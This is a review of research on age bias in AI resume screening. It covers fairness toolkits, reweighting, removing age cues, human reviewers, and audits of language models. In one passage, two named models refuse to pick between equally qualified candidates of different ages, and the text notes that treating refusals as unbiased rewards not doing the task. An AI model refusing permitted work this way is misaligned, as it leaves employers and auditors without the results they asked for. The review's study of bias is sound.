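Each treatment lowered the younger group's rate by as much as it raised the older group's, to the nearest tenth of a percentage point, so the overall rate stayed at about 64%. This is odd because none of the six methods guarantees it. Harris may have adjusted a cut-off to keep the number of invitations constant, but he doesn't say so.

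The comparison between the toolkits is weak. If the test set was a third of the decisions, with 288 for each age, the 95% margin of error on a gap is about 8 points either way. That is larger than both remaining gaps and much larger than the difference between them. Both toolkits' adversarial methods use the same basic algorithm, so the difference between 11.9 and 10.9 points probably comes from settings or chance. AIF360 also offers exponentiated gradient, so a developer can use that method without choosing Fairlearn. Harris doesn't explain how he combined Fairlearn's exponentiated gradient with its adversarial classifier, although each trains a model in its own way.

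### Whether age bias is harder to remove

Harris concludes that the toolkits were better at reducing gender and race bias than age bias. He bases this on the published statistical parity differences before and after the best treatment from each toolkit:

| Trait | Untreated, as published | After AI Fairness 360 | After Fairlearn | Fall with AI Fairness 360 | Untreated, from the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
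| Age | 0.308 | 0.069 | 0.101 | 0.239 (78%) | 0.233 |
| Gender | 0.206 | 0.038 | 0.049 | 0.168 (82%) | 0.041 |
| Race | 0.153 | 0.018 | 0.026 | 0.135 (88%) | 0.012 |

In these figures, the age gap fell the most in absolute terms but the least in proportion. It started as the largest of the three gaps, so it isn't surprising that it remained the largest. The conclusion that age bias is harder to remove depends on the percentages in the fifth column.

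Those percentages don't match the selection rates. Based on the rates, the age gap fell from 0.233 to 0.025, or by 89%, which is about the same as the published fall for race. The bigger problem is that Harris's selection rates imply untreated gender and race gaps of 0.041 and 0.012, while the results table starts from 0.206 and 0.153. Using relative gaps doesn't explain the difference, because they would be only 0.062 and 0.019.

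If the rates are right and the treated values are ordinary differences, AI Fairness 360 barely changed the gender gap (0.041 to 0.038) and made the race gap slightly worse (0.012 to 0.018). Harris doesn't give selection rates by gender or race after treatment, so readers can't check this from the paper. The experiment is good evidence that the raters and the model discriminated more by age than by gender or race, but weak evidence that age bias is harder to reduce.

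### The missing accuracy

To show that a treatment is useful, a developer has to report how well the treated model still chooses applicants, because inviting 64% of applicants at random would close the age gap more completely than either toolkit did. Harris gives no accuracy figure before or after treatment.

His other numbers allow two rough estimates, and they disagree. One comes from equalized odds, the last step in the AI Fairness 360 combination. Recall that *T*′ and *F*′ are the shares of qualified and unqualified applicants whom the system selects, and that "qualified" here means that a rater invited the candidate. If both are equal across ages, then

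gap in selection rates = (*T*′ − *F*′) × (0.753 − 0.531)

A remaining gap of 0.025 means *T*′ − *F*′ is only about 0.11. The system would then select about 68% of the candidates the raters had invited and 57% of those they had rejected. Its decisions would match the raters' about 59% of the time, compared with 64% if it invited everyone.

The other estimate uses the Theil index, which measures inequality between individuals. AI Fairness 360 calculates it by giving each applicant a "benefit" based on how the model's decision compares with the label: 2 if wrongly selected, 1 if correctly classified and 0 if wrongly rejected. When the number selected equals the number labeled for selection, as it did here, the index is 1.39 times the share of applicants wrongly selected. An index of 0.16 would mean that the fully treated system agreed with the raters about 77% of the time. But the same formula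 gives only 52% for the untreated model, which is hard to believe of a network trained to imitate the raters. Harris may have calculated the index differently.

Neither estimate is reliable, and the range between them runs from a useful system to a nearly random one. Agreement with biased raters is also a poor standard, since a fair system should sometimes disagree with them. A better test would have been to ask the recruiters to rank the 12 original CVs without age cues, then check whether the treated model preserved that ranking.

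The recruiters' approval of all 12 CVs is also a strength. The candidates at both ages were equally suitable, so equal selection rates are clearly the right target. Real applicants of different ages may differ in qualifications, so a developer who forces their selection rates to be equal has to justify it.

Twelve CVs for one IT job are also a narrow basis for conclusions about screening in general. Harris expected the toolkits to be far less practical with more varied resumes, and thought they took too much effort for most companies. In 2024 he tested the toolkits together with human reviewers, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *A New Standard for Ethical Hiring* (2025).

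### Later debiasing results

Researchers have published more debiasing methods since 2023, but the studies closest to Harris's don't repeat his comparison of age, gender and race on resumes. Assafuah, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Stage Framework for Bias Detection and Mitigation in AI-Driven Recruitment Systems*, also combine changes to the data, the training and the outputs. They say no earlier work had done this in a single process for recruitment, although Harris had combined the same three stages in 2020. Their last stage gives each group its own cut-off score and searches for cut-offs that bring the adverse impact ratio to at least 0.8.

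Before treatment, the ratio was as low as 0.19 and the largest differences in selection rates exceeded 27 points. After treatment, all three types of model that Assafuah and colleagues tested reached 0.8, with differences of 2.9 to 5.3 points. Accuracy fell by at most 4.2 points, from between 80.7% and 81.6%. These results are consistent with Harris's finding that combined treatment can remove most of a gap, and they include the kind of accuracy figure that his paper lacks. Assafuah and colleagues also averaged their results over five runs.

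However, their data are 1994 US census records of 45,175 people, not job applications. The outcome is a person's income bracket, and they treated high earners as the people hired. Their audit covers gender, race and age, but the main results don't separate the three. Even a separate result for age might have little relevance to older applicants, because people in their early twenties are more likely to be the disadvantaged group in income data. Separate cut-offs also leave the order of the scores unchanged, so they wouldn't help an older applicant near the bottom of a list that a recruiter reads from the top.

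The other recent work closest to Harris's leaves out either age or hiring. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) studies adversarial debiasing for models that score CVs, but only for gender. *DebFilter* (2026) changes the apparent age of people in generated pictures, such as a clockmaker or a barista. That method wouldn't necessarily make a screening model fairer to older applicants.

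### Methods for age as a number

Harris compared candidates of about 35 with candidates of about 55. A treatment that closes the gap between those two groups may leave a 62-year-old as badly off as before, or may move the penalty to people in their forties. Several newer methods avoid this problem by treating age as a number, and a developer could apply them to resume data.

Adversarial debiasing can already do this in principle. Fairlearn accepts age as a number and trains the adversary to predict it by minimizing squared error. But such an adversary learns only the average age for each output. In the four-band example from the previous section, the selected applicants are 38.8 years old on average and the rejected ones 40.3, although people in their 50s are selected less than half as often as people in their 30s. An adversary that receives only the yes-or-no decisions would barely beat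 chance, so the method would correct little. Giving the adversary age bands instead of a number would expose the gap.

*FairReweighing* (2025) changes the influence of each training example. The usual form of reweighing gives an example the weight

*w* = P(*A*)P(*Y*) ÷ P(*A*, *Y*)

which is how common its combination of age and label would be if the two were unrelated, divided by how common it really is. In Harris's data, half the candidates are older and the raters invited 64.2% of all candidates, so one would expect older invited candidates to make up 32.1% of the decisions. They make up only 26.6%, so each of them gets a weight of 1.21. Younger invited candidates get 0.85, older rejected ones 0.76 and younger rejected ones 1.45. With these weights, the training data show the same invitation rate at both ages. *FairReweighing* replaces the shares with estimated densities, which allows it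 to handle age as a number without bands.

Its goal is separation, the general form of equalized odds. The paper criticises equal selection rates as a goal because even a perfectly accurate model would count as biased if the true outcomes differed between groups. That objection is fair when the labels are true, but it doesn't apply to labels like those from Harris's raters, where the difference between the groups is the bias.

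*Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression* (2026) adds a penalty to training when the average score varies with a trait such as age. Calculating the penalty requires estimating the average score at each age, which is a second prediction problem inside the main one. By design, the penalty applies only to the average and not to the rest of the distribution, so selection rates can still differ by age when an employer uses a cut-off. Suppose 35-year-olds and 55-year-olds both score 50 on average, with normally distributed scores and standard deviations of 15 and 10 respectively. A cut-off of 65 selects 15.9% of the younger group and 6.7% of the older one, a ratio of 0.42.

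*Machine Learning with Multitype Protected Attributes* (2025) therefore aims for scores whose whole distribution is independent of the protected traits. Its method can also handle several traits of different types at once, such as age as a number and gender as a category. This could matter for older women, whom Neumark, Burn and Button found to face the clearest discrimination. A model can have equal selection rates across ages and across genders and still reject older women more often than any other group.

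*Fair Representation Learning for Continuous Sensitive Attributes* (2025) converts each person's data, before any scoring model is trained, into a new set of numbers whose distribution should be the same at every age. Any model can then train on those numbers, which would suit a vendor whose clients build their own scoring models. The vendor would still have to test each finished system on applicants whose ages are known, because the conversion is learned from a limited sample that may include few of the oldest applicants.

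## Removing age cues and adding human reviewers

An employer that buys a ready-made screening system often can't retrain it, which rules out most of the methods in the previous section. The employer can still remove age cues from resumes before the system screens them and have people review the results. Removing cues works only if the rest of the resume doesn't reveal the applicant's age, and human review works only if the reviewers are less biased than the system and willing to overrule it.

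### Removing the cues

The procedure has five steps:

1. Copy applicants' ages into a separate file that the screening system can't read, because the later checks need them.
2. Delete dates of birth and graduation years.
3. Cut off the work history at 15 to 20 years ago.
4. Replace dated terms with current ones for the same skill, such as "spreadsheets" for "Lotus 1-2-3".
5. Train a second model to guess applicants' ages from what remains.

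In his 2023 paper, Harris recommended capping experience and omitting degree dates. He credits the cap to other experts and expects it to do more good than harm, but he didn't test it. He could have done so with his own CVs, because the two changes together would have removed both age cues he lists.

The cap only partly hides an applicant's age. Someone who left education at 22 and has worked ever since reaches a 15-year cap at 37. Applicants of 40 and 60 then look alike, but both still look older than an applicant of 30, whose resume shows eight years. On Liepin the age penalty began at around 30, so a cap would have hidden only part of what recruiters were reacting to. The oldest job listed can also reveal a longer career if it is a senior one, such as regional manager, because few people start at that level.

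Whether the cap helps older applicants depends on how the system treats long careers. In the earlier example, the model deducts 0.8 points for each year of work history, so a 55-year-old with 32 years of work scores 16 points less than a 35-year-old with 12. A 15-year cap shrinks that gap to 2.4 points. But if a system adds one point per year, the same cap cuts the older applicant's lead from 20 points to 3. An employer can find out which case applies by scoring the same resumes with and without the early years.

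### Testing whether age still shows

*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) describes this kind of test for gender and ethnicity. The researchers anonymise German resumes written by language models, neutralise gendered wording, and train classifiers to predict each trait from the remaining text. The classifiers use word weights known as TF–IDF, which are high for words that appear often in one resume but in few others. If the classifiers can still predict a trait, the text contains information about it.

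To test for age, an auditor trains the second model on applicants whose ages are known and tries it on other applicants. A simple measure is how often the model correctly identifies the older of two applicants picked at random, one over 50 and one under 40. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. With 100 test applicants in each group, a model that cannot detect age would usually score between 42% and 58%. The auditor should run the same test on the original resumes for comparison. If the model was right 95% of the time before the clean-up and 85% afterwards, the clean-up has achieved little.

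If the model is based on word weights, the auditor can also use them to see which words reveal age most clearly. The auditor can delete words unrelated to the job, such as hobbies, but may have to keep job titles and skills. A simple model may miss patterns that a language model would detect, such as the order of job titles, so the auditor should also try a stronger model before concluding that the text no longer reveals age.

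Even if the second model guesses well, the screening system may not be using the same information, so the auditor also needs to compare selection rates by age before and after the clean-up.

### What recruiters did without the birth date

Research on human recruiters shows how much a resume can still reveal about age after the birth date is removed. Derous and Decoster (2017), in *Implicit Age Cues in Resumes*, asked 610 personnel professionals to rate four fictitious men for a job as a project manager. The men's resumes showed equivalent qualifications but not how many years they had worked. Two had names that pilot testers associated with older people (Frans and Fons), and two had younger-sounding names (Jens and Niels). Their hobbies were either old-fashioned, such as bridge or keeping pigeons, or modern, such as snowboarding or serving on a lifeboat crew.

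Some of the professionals also saw dates of birth, which made the men with older names 54 and the others 26. The rest saw no dates. These are the average ratings out of five across both conditions:

| | Modern hobbies | Old-fashioned hobbies |
|---|---|---|
| Younger-sounding name | 3.79 | 3.21 |
| Older-sounding name | 3.54 | 3.32 |

Old-fashioned hobbies lowered the rating by 0.40 points on average, while an older name lowered it by only 0.07. Both effects were statistically significant, and neither depended significantly on whether the professionals saw a date of birth. Hiding the date of birth therefore didn't protect applicants from these subtler cues.

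But the large effect of hobbies is not clear evidence of age discrimination. Recruiters gave the lowest rating to the man with a young name and old-fashioned hobbies, not to the one who seemed oldest. Derous and Decoster suggest that he didn't fit the recruiters' image of a young applicant. The recruiters may also have preferred serving on a lifeboat crew to keeping pigeons because it suggests teamwork, whatever the applicant's age. The name is a cleaner cue to age, and its effect was small.

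Professionals who saw no dates of birth rated all applicants slightly lower. Derous and Decoster report that this explained 2% of the variation in ratings, though their test statistic implies about 1%. Harris attributes the lower ratings to an impression that applicants were being deceptive, but Derous and Decoster did not measure this. They suggest instead that omitting a date of birth breaks a convention, since applicants in much of Western Europe normally state it. That explanation may not apply in countries where resumes usually leave it out.

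The experiment is a weak test of hiding birth dates in general, because showing them had little effect. The gap between older and younger names was about the same whether or not recruiters could see that one man was 54 and the other 26. Hiding age could help more where stating it reduces applicants' chances of an interview. In a master's thesis, Ozel cites a 2020 study by Neumark in which recruiters did not favour younger candidates while age was hidden during CV screening, but did favour them when making job offers, after interviews had revealed the candidates' ages. Hiding age may therefore get older applicants more interviews but not more jobs.

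### Whether software reacts the same way

A trained model can learn recruiters' reactions to subtle cues. Harris's network reproduced its raters' age gap almost exactly, and a model trained on the ratings above could learn to mark down people who keep pigeons, even if it contained no information linking pigeons to age. A system that reads only qualifications and job titles would not have this problem, so deleting names and the hobbies section is an easy precaution.

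A missing date can lower the score that hiring software gives a resume. A parser that calculates experience from dates may record zero years when it finds none. A model may also have learned to associate incomplete resumes with rejection. Both problems are more likely when an employer gives shortened resumes to a system trained on full ones.

An employer can check how deleting dates affects scores by scoring the same resumes with and without each date. If deleting a date lowers every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, though a fixed cutoff will reject more people. The risk is greater for an applicant who deletes the date on their own, because the system then compares an incomplete resume with complete ones. Advising job seekers to leave out their graduation year can therefore backfire, even when deleting the year from every resume would not.

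### The cost of losing early experience

A cap can remove the experience that best qualifies someone for a job. Suppose a hospital wants a manager who has worked in intensive care. One applicant was an intensive care nurse from 1998 to 2006 and has managed other departments since. In 2026, a 15-year cap would remove the nursing work from this applicant's record, while a 38-year-old who did the same work more recently would still get credit for it. The cap makes the system less accurate and less fair to the older applicant.

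Harris acknowledges that a cap on job history may hide meaningful early experience, but he concludes that limiting the attention paid to job history and degree dates can keep such experience from being overlooked. Deleting early jobs can't have that effect, though ignoring dates could.

A better approach is to check the full work history against the job's requirements before removing anything. The nurse's record then becomes "at least three years in intensive care: yes", which shows she is qualified without showing when she did the work or how long she has worked in total. Derous and Decoster suggest that checklists of competencies and experience might replace free-form resume reading. They also mention employers who ask for anonymous work samples instead of resumes. Checklists take more preparation than a cap because someone has to decide what the job requires. If a skill goes out of date,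 the employer can ask whether the applicant has used it recently, but should be able to explain why that matters.

Deleting personal details can also remove context that would have helped an applicant. Derous and Decoster cite a French field experiment in which employers became less likely to invite minority applicants to interviews when resumes were anonymous. One explanation is that recruiters judge a gap in employment more harshly when they don't know the person's circumstances. The experiment wasn't about age, but an older applicant whose employer closed down could face the same problem.

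### Combining reviewers with fairness toolkits

Many employers already rely on people to catch a system's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review.

In his 2024 paper, *Combining Human-in-the-Loop Systems and AI Fairness Toolkits*, Harris tested whether human reviewers and fairness toolkits reduce age bias. According to the IEEE Computer Society, he compared reviewers alone, toolkits alone and the two together, using measures that included statistical parity difference and the adverse impact ratio, and found that the combination reduced age bias most. Kaya and Bogers describe the result the same way, and *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) cites the paper in support of using both.

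None of these three accounts gives the size of the reduction, the number of reviewers or what the reviewers saw. They support the direction of the result, but an employer can't use them to work out how much reviewers add to a toolkit or whether the improvement would justify the reviewers' wages.

Harris's earlier data show how human reviewers could bring back the age gap that the toolkit reduced. His best debiased model passed 65.4% of younger candidates and 62.9% of older ones. Suppose people with the same preferences as his original raters then reviewed everyone who passed, and invited 75.3% of the younger candidates and 53.1% of the older ones. The final rates would be 0.654 × 0.753 = 49.2% and 0.629 × 0.531 = 33.4%. The adverse impact ratio would be 0.68, almost the same as the model's 0.69 before debiasing.

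Choosing older reviewers wouldn't necessarily solve this, because they may not favour older applicants. In Derous and Decoster's experiment, older professionals rated applicants with old-sounding names or old-fashioned hobbies slightly lower than younger professionals did. Derous and Decoster still recommend mixed-age hiring teams, along with training.

### Reviewers who follow a biased recommendation

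Human reviewers with no strong bias of their own can still pass on a system's bias. Wilson and colleagues tested this for race, not age. They analysed 1,526 screening decisions by 528 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. In each task, a participant had four minutes to read five resumes and choose three candidates to interview. Two White candidates and two from another racial group had similar qualifications. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified, and the researchers discarded any decision that selected that person.

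This design forced participants to choose both qualified candidates from one group and only one from the other. The outcome was how often the White candidates were in the majority. Participants first decided without any recommendations and then saw simulated AI recommendations with different degrees of bias. The moderate bias was based on how three real language models had ranked resumes. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs, such as sales engineer and nurse practitioner, with adverse impact ratios calculated from them:

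| Recommendations | Recommendations favouring White candidates | Participants favouring White candidates | Adverse impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% | 0.99 |
| Balanced | 50.0% | 48.8% | 0.98 |
| Moderate bias for White candidates | 73.7% | 75.0% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for White candidates | 100% | 90.4% | 0.58 |
| Moderate bias for other candidates | 26.3% | 25.0% | 0.71 |
| Severe bias for other candidates | 0% | 9.3% | 0.57 |

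Participants treated the groups almost equally until they saw biased recommendations. They then followed the moderate bias almost exactly and resisted the severe bias only a little. All four biased conditions would fail the four-fifths rule, even though a person made every final decision.

Distrusting the system only partly protected participants from its bias. Those who called the recommendations unimportant barely changed their choices when a severe bias matched common racial stereotypes about jobs, but their choices shifted by 49 percentage points on average when the bias went against those stereotypes. They may have recognised only the bias that matched a familiar stereotype. A system that rejects older applicants for technology jobs would also match a common stereotype, so sceptical reviewers might notice it, but the experiment can't show whether they would.

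Some participants took an implicit association test before screening. The test measured how quickly they paired racial groups with high or low status. Taking it first appeared to make choices up to 13 percentage points less stereotypical, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and participants' test scores didn't predict their decisions. This is too little evidence to justify buying bias training for reviewers.

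The participants had nothing to lose by choosing badly, could not look for other candidates, and were mostly not professional recruiters. These conditions may have made them more willing to follow the recommendations than a recruiter would be. But they had about a minute for each qualified resume, and many recruiters are just as rushed.

### The Danish job portal

Kaya and Bogers found a more encouraging result among professional recruiters at Jobindex, though for gender rather than age. They studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. For each vacancy, the recruiter could use or ignore the software's list of 100 recommended candidates.

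If Jobindex had simply contacted the top recommendations, the adverse impact ratio for women would have been 0.70. The ratio was 0.81 for recruiters who ignored the list and 0.85 for those who looked at it and then searched for others. In the second group, it was 0.79 for candidates they contacted from the list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards, so much of the correction came from their own searches.

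Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and software together are fairer than either alone. The evidence that the combination is fairer than software is stronger than the evidence that it is fairer than recruiters, because recruiters chose when to use the software's list. The vacancies where they used it already differed from the others before anyone reviewed a candidate. The top recommendations had a ratio of 0.71 for vacancies where recruiters used the list and 0.70 overall, which implies roughly 0.68 where they ignored it. That difference of 0.03 is most of the 0.04 by which the combination beat unaided recruiters, so using the list may have made little difference to how fairly recruiters searched.

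The ratios also compare women and men across the whole database, not among people qualified for each job. Some of the gap could reflect the mix of vacancies, since many more men than women have CVs in fields such as construction. Kaya and Bogers leave tests for age and comparisons within qualified groups to later research.

Even so, the study suggests why review worked better at Jobindex than in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues. Recruiters at Jobindex could look beyond the software's choices, and their selections became more balanced as they examined candidates more closely. When they used the list, the ratio rose from 0.73 among the candidates they saw to 0.78 among those whose details they opened and 0.85 among those they contacted. Reviewers who see only a shortlist can't help anyone the software has rejected. If the software passes 20% of older applicants and 40% of younger ones,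 a reviewer who treats everyone on the shortlist equally leaves the ratio at 0.5.

Reviewers can also pay less attention as a tool improves. Kaya and Bogers cite research by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with lower-quality AI. He called the loss of attention with better AI "falling asleep at the wheel". An employer can't assume that reviewers who catch mistakes at first will keep looking for them.

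Neither study shows how reviewers would treat older applicants. In the American experiment, people were even-handed about race before they saw any recommendations. But Harris's raters showed strong age bias, and employers in correspondence studies are also biased by age. Reviewers who are supposed to correct an age-biased system may therefore add their own bias to it.

### When to use each fix

Deleting birth dates, graduation years, photographs and hobbies is worth doing in most systems because it is easy and these details rarely matter for the job. A cap on experience is harder to justify. It makes sense only if tests show that the system penalises long careers, the vendor won't fix the model, and a checklist preserves any earlier experience the job requires. If the second model can still tell older applicants from younger ones, the clean-up hasn't hidden age. If the gap in selection rates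 also hasn't narrowed, the employer should ask the vendor to debias the model or stop using it. If qualified older applicants score lower after the clean-up, it is removing their qualifications along with their age.

Human review is worth paying for when reviewers have time to read the resumes, have the authority to overrule the system, and also see a random sample of the applicants it rejected. Reviewers should record their own judgment before they see the score. Wilson and colleagues didn't test that order, but their participants were even-handed until they saw recommendations. The employer should then compare the adverse impact ratio before and after review. An unchanged ratio means the reviewers aren't correcting the age gap, and a lower one means they are making it worse.

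Reviewers who almost never overrule the system may be agreeing with good decisions or just approving whatever it suggests. The employer can check by adding a few fictional resumes for well-qualified older applicants and deliberately giving them low scores. If reviewers reject these applicants, they aren't catching the system's mistakes.

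## Do language models favour younger or older applicants?

Language models have favoured older applicants in some experiments and younger ones in others. Which group they favour depends on the job, the model and how the researchers ask the question. Most of the preferences are small, and some have little to do with age. An employer that screens resumes with a language model therefore has to test its own system.

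### How old women and men look online

Women and men in the American workforce are about the same age. In *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025), Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan found that online media do not reflect this. They analysed nearly 1.4 million images and videos, many of the kind that developers use to train AI systems.

In the largest part of this work, researchers searched Google for pictures of 3,495 social categories, such as "doctor" and "neighbour", and paid people to judge the age and gender of the faces. The women looked younger than the men. Misjudged ages can't explain the whole gap, because it also appeared among celebrities whose dates of birth are public. Women were 6.5 years younger than men in pictures from the film site IMDb and 3.27 years younger in those from Wikipedia. Text showed a similar pattern: in GPT-2 Large, an early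 OpenAI language model, categories more strongly associated with men were also more strongly associated with older age (a correlation of 0.87).

Guilbeault and colleagues then tested whether such images change people's beliefs. They randomly assigned 459 Americans to search Google for pictures of occupations or of unrelated things, such as apples. Both groups estimated the average age of people in various occupations. Compared with the control group, participants who had picked an image of a woman guessed 1.75 years lower and those who had picked a man guessed 0.64 years higher, which implies a gap of about 2.4 years. The article also reports a direct gap of 5.46 years, but participants chose their own images, so the smaller figure is safer. People in the control group already thought that workers in occupations they saw as female were 2.15 years younger, and searching for images of occupations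 widened this gap by 0.84 years.

The control group also gave an ideal hiring age for each occupation, and these ages tended to be higher for occupations they associated with men (a correlation of 0.58). Because this compares jobs rather than applicants for the same job, it doesn't show that participants would turn down a 55-year-old woman for a post they would offer to a man of the same age.

### The resumes ChatGPT wrote and scored

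In June 2024 Guilbeault and colleagues had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 resumes, 20 for each combination of 32 names and 54 occupations. Half the names were female, and the researchers matched the male and female names for popularity, ethnicity and the age they suggest. ChatGPT still made the women 1.6 years younger than the men, with graduation dates 1.3 years more recent and 0.9 years less relevant experience.

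The same model then scored every resume from 1 to 100. Scores rose with the applicant's age, with a correlation of 0.27, so age accounts for about 7% of the variation (0.27² = 0.07). After adjusting for occupation and name, each extra year of age added 0.04 points. Scores rose by 0.04 points a year more for men than for women, and older men scored highest. Among young applicants, women scored higher than men.

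At 0.04 points per year of age, a 60-year-old applicant scores 1.2 points more than a 30-year-old. How much this affects who passes a cutoff depends on how widely scores vary within each age group. If scores in both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, a cutoff that 10% of the 30-year-olds pass would be passed by about 19% of the 60-year-olds, giving an adverse impact ratio of 0.53 for the younger group. With a standard deviation of 10 points, about 12% of the 60-year-olds would pass, and the ratio would be 0.81.

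Older applicants scored higher, so the result clearly isn't a penalty for being old, but it isn't good evidence of a preference for older people either. GPT-4o mini made up each applicant's age and career together, so the older applicants generally had more experience. A model that ignored age and rewarded experience would produce the same pattern. To separate the effects of age and experience, the researchers would have had to vary age while keeping relevant experience the same.

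If women lost points only because the model made them 1.6 years younger, they would lose about 0.06 points out of 100 (1.6 years × 0.04 points per year). The model could do more harm when it writes resumes than when it scores them. A woman who gives a chatbot few details and asks it to draft her resume may get one that shows a shorter career than a man's would, and she may not notice what is missing.

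*Minimal But Conditional* (2026), an audit of three newer models, supports the explanation based on experience. The models favoured candidates who appeared more experienced, but most of this preference came from how the test resumes were built rather than from age bias. A modest effect remained when the prompt was casual. To provoke bias, the audit also used weaker candidates, looser prompts and the "culture fit" language that real employers use. Gaps by race and gender stayed very small throughout.

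### Older names for senior jobs

First names suggest age without adding any experience, so they avoid part of this problem. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Name Age Perception on Job Recommendations in LLMs*, used 117 American names that people in an earlier survey had associated with someone under 30 or over 45. They told six models to pick one candidate from each pair, matched by race and gender and described as having identical qualifications and experience. The median worker is over 45 in some of the 30 jobs tested, such as chief executive, and under 30 in the rest, such as cashier.

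All six models usually picked the older-sounding name for jobs with older workers. For jobs with younger workers, five usually picked the younger-sounding name, but a small version of DeepSeek-R1 usually picked the older-sounding one. The differences were statistically significant for at least 25 of the 30 jobs in every model.

Averaging results across jobs can hide this kind of bias. Suppose a model picks the older name 70% of the time for one set of jobs and 30% of the time for another set of the same size, which includes cashier jobs. Its overall rate is 50%, which looks fair, but a 58-year-old applying to be a cashier faces a large disadvantage. An audit should therefore report results for each type of job.

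The models responded more to how old a name sounds than to the actual age of the people who have it. The link between names and jobs became weaker when Kamruzzaman and Kim used American birth records to sort names by the average age of the people who have them. An auditor who picks names from birth records alone could therefore miss part of the effect, so the names should also sound the right age to people familiar with them.

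The researchers also asked the models to explain a sample of their choices. Gemma, a Google model, chose Donald over Hunter as chief executive, and its explanation linked the name Donald to an older generation and therefore to experience and authority. GPT-4o chose Jayvon over Leroy for a fast-food job, and its explanation said the name Jayvon is more common in customer service. These explanations illustrate the stereotypes, but a model's stated reason isn't reliable evidence of what determined its choice.

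The experiment also gave the models only names to choose by, and did not let them answer that the candidates were equal. A full resume includes qualifications and work history, so the effect of a name could be much smaller there. Derous and Decoster found that older-sounding names had only a small effect on human recruiters who read whole resumes.

Bhetwal, Mert and Whitehouse (2026), in *Name-Bias in Large Language Models*, report a preference for older names, but their test is weak evidence about hiring. They gave small models sentences with a blank and two names to choose from, one popular in the 1980s and one in the 2010s. Of the five models in their results, four favoured the 1980s names and a Llama model very slightly favoured the 2010s names. Many of the sentences describe adults, such as someone filing taxes or attending a 20th high school reunion. Choosing the older name for these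 is sensible because the people with the newer names are still children or in their mid-teens.

The study's more useful result is that the models favoured whichever name came first. Depending on the model, the odds of choosing the first name were between 2.5 and 22 times those of choosing the second. An audit that always listed the younger candidate first would mistake this order effect for a very large bias towards younger candidates.

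### Opinions and forced choices

In its opinion test, *BiasLab* gave ten models two opposing statements in 12 languages, one favouring younger workers and the other favouring older workers. It scored each reply from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). A model's overall lean is half the difference between its average scores for the two statements. The paper reports that nine of the ten models leaned towards older workers, while the tenth, MiMo V2 Flash, had no significant lean.

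The separate averages give a different picture. These are the results for five of the models:

| Model | Agreement that younger workers are better to hire | Agreement that older workers are better to hire | Lean towards older workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | −1.47 | −0.91 | 0.28 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.92 | −0.43 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −1.12 | −0.03 | 0.55 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.94 | +0.59 | 0.77 |
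| MiMo V2 Flash | −0.88 | −1.02 | −0.07 |

Only Llama 4 Maverick agreed on average that older workers are better to hire. The other nine models disagreed with both statements, and for most of them the "lean" means they disagreed more strongly that younger workers are better to hire. The paper describes the models as endorsing older workers, which is a misreading of its own figures. Its formula reverses the sign of the scores for the second statement, and the published totals add up only if the models disagreed with that statement. The table restores the original signs.

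Rejecting both statements is a reasonable response to a crude generalisation, so *BiasLab* is weak evidence that models prefer older workers.

In September 2026 the same research group compared such opinions with hiring decisions in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026). They ran eight audit tools on ten models, with questions about age. On one tool, *BiasLab*, the models again leaned towards older workers. Another tool described equally good candidates of different ages and required the models to hire one. The models that answered tended to hire the younger candidate. The same set of models can therefore appear to favour older or younger people, depending on whether they are asked for an opinion or a decision.

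A hiring decision is closer to what a screening system does, so the lean towards younger candidates deserves more weight. But this part of the test had only 12 questions, each asked three times, and two of the ten models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4, gave no usable answer because they would not choose between candidates who differed in age. Both did choose when the candidates differed in social class, so they weren't avoiding hiring decisions altogether.

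Guey and colleagues recommend reporting refusals separately. Counting a refusal as an unbiased answer would reward a model for not doing the task, and leaving it out would hide a difference that matters to the employer. A model that refuses in a bare test may not refuse in screening, where it sees a full resume with a graduation year and nobody mentions age.

The eight tools also agreed only weakly on which models were most biased by age. Kendall's W, which is 0 when rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical, was 0.32. This was based on only seven models, and the agreement was no longer statistically significant once the researchers left out tools that barely distinguished between models. A vendor's claim to have "the least age-biased model" on one benchmark is therefore little help to a buyer choosing a model.

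### Telling the model not to discriminate

An employer that can't retrain a model can still change its prompt. In 2023 Tamkin and colleagues asked an early Claude model to make hypothetical decisions about people of different ages, races and genders, and found that careful prompt wording could greatly reduce discrimination. Adding an instruction to a prompt takes almost no effort, so it is an obvious first thing to try.

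Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that simple instructions against bias stopped working when the task included realistic details: company names, descriptions of company culture from careers pages, and demands such as accepting only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between racial or gender groups. An employer should test an instruction inside the full prompt it will use, including the job description and the cutoff.

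Karvonen and Marks got better results by changing the model's internal calculations. A model turns the text of a resume into long lists of numbers. The researchers looked for directions in these numbers that correspond to race and gender, and neutralised them while the model was running. This reduced the gaps in every setting they tested.

The researchers didn't test the method on age, where it would probably be harder to use. Age cues overlap with experience, so neutralising a direction for age could make the model worse at recognising a good career. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which an employer that rents a commercial model doesn't have.

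### Building test resumes

An auditor testing a language model needs resumes whose relative quality is known. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to make them. The auditor lists the required and preferred qualifications from a real job description, and a language model writes a basic resume that meets exactly the requirements. The auditor then makes a stronger version by adding preferred qualifications, a weaker one by removing required ones, and an equal one by rewording the text. People should check a sample, because the rewriting sometimes changes only the summary at the top.

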